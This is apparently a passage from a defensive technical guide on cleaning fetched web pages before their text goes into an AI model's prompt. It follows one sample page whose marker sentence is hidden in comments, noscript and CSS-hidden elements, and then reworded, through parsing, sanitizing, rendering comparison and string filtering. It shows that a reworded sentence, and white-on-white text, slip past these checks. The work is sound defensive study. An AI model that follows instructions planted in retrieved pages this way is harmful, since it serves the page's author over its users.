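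Programmers can enforce the rule by giving approved text its own data type and making functions that parse HTML reject that type. Browsers have a related feature called Trusted Types. According to Mozilla, a strict policy can allow `setHTML` while blocking less safe ways of inserting HTML. When the system displays approved text on a web page, it should encode the special characters or assign the text to `textContent`, which creates no markup.

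### One page from the server to the prompt

The following page combines several problems. Its stylesheet hides everything in the class `note`, and the last two sentences are reworded versions of the marker sentence:

```html
<!doctype html>
<link rel="stylesheet" href="cafe.css">
<p>Café open daily</p>
<!--> The kettle is green. <!-- -->
<noscript><p hidden>The kettle is green.</p></noscript>
<p class="note">The kettle is the colour of grass.</p>
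<p>The kettle looks like a lime.</p>
```

The pipeline saves the server's response and decodes it as UTF-8, as the header specifies. The pipeline cannot detect whether the server sent visitors a different page.

It then parses the page once, using a parser that follows the HTML standard, with the scripting flag off. The sentence after `<!-->` becomes ordinary text, and the paragraph inside `noscript` becomes an element with a `hidden` attribute. A parser bug could still lose or move text, and anything a script would have added to the page is missing.

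The sanitizer deletes comments, `noscript` elements and anything with a `hidden` attribute from this tree. The sentence about grass remains because the stylesheet hides it and nothing in the HTML marks it as hidden.

Next, a headless browser loads the saved page with its stylesheet. The pipeline compares the tree's text with `innerText` and drops the sentence about grass, which appears only in the tree. White text on a white background would pass this comparison, since `innerText` includes it. Detecting it would require comparing the text with an image of the page, which would take more computation and could introduce transcription errors.

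The extractor walks the sanitized tree and writes the remaining text in the small format:

```
P	Café open daily
P	The kettle is green.
P	The kettle looks like a lime.
```

On this page, the format loses nothing important. On a price list, it could separate the prices from the items they belong to.

The final check searches these lines for "kettle is green" and removes the second line. It misses the sentence about the lime, which has the same meaning in different words. A filter such as PISanitizer might remove a reworded instruction, but it might also remove legitimate directions from a page of recipes.

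The pipeline stores the two approved lines with the original bytes and the software versions. Any mistake in the approval stays in memory until someone repeats the check. When a question matches the page, the system copies the lines into the prompt without parsing them as markup:

```
Café open daily
The kettle looks like a lime.
```

Anyone who visits the page can also see the sentence about the lime. If it were an instruction, the model could still follow it.
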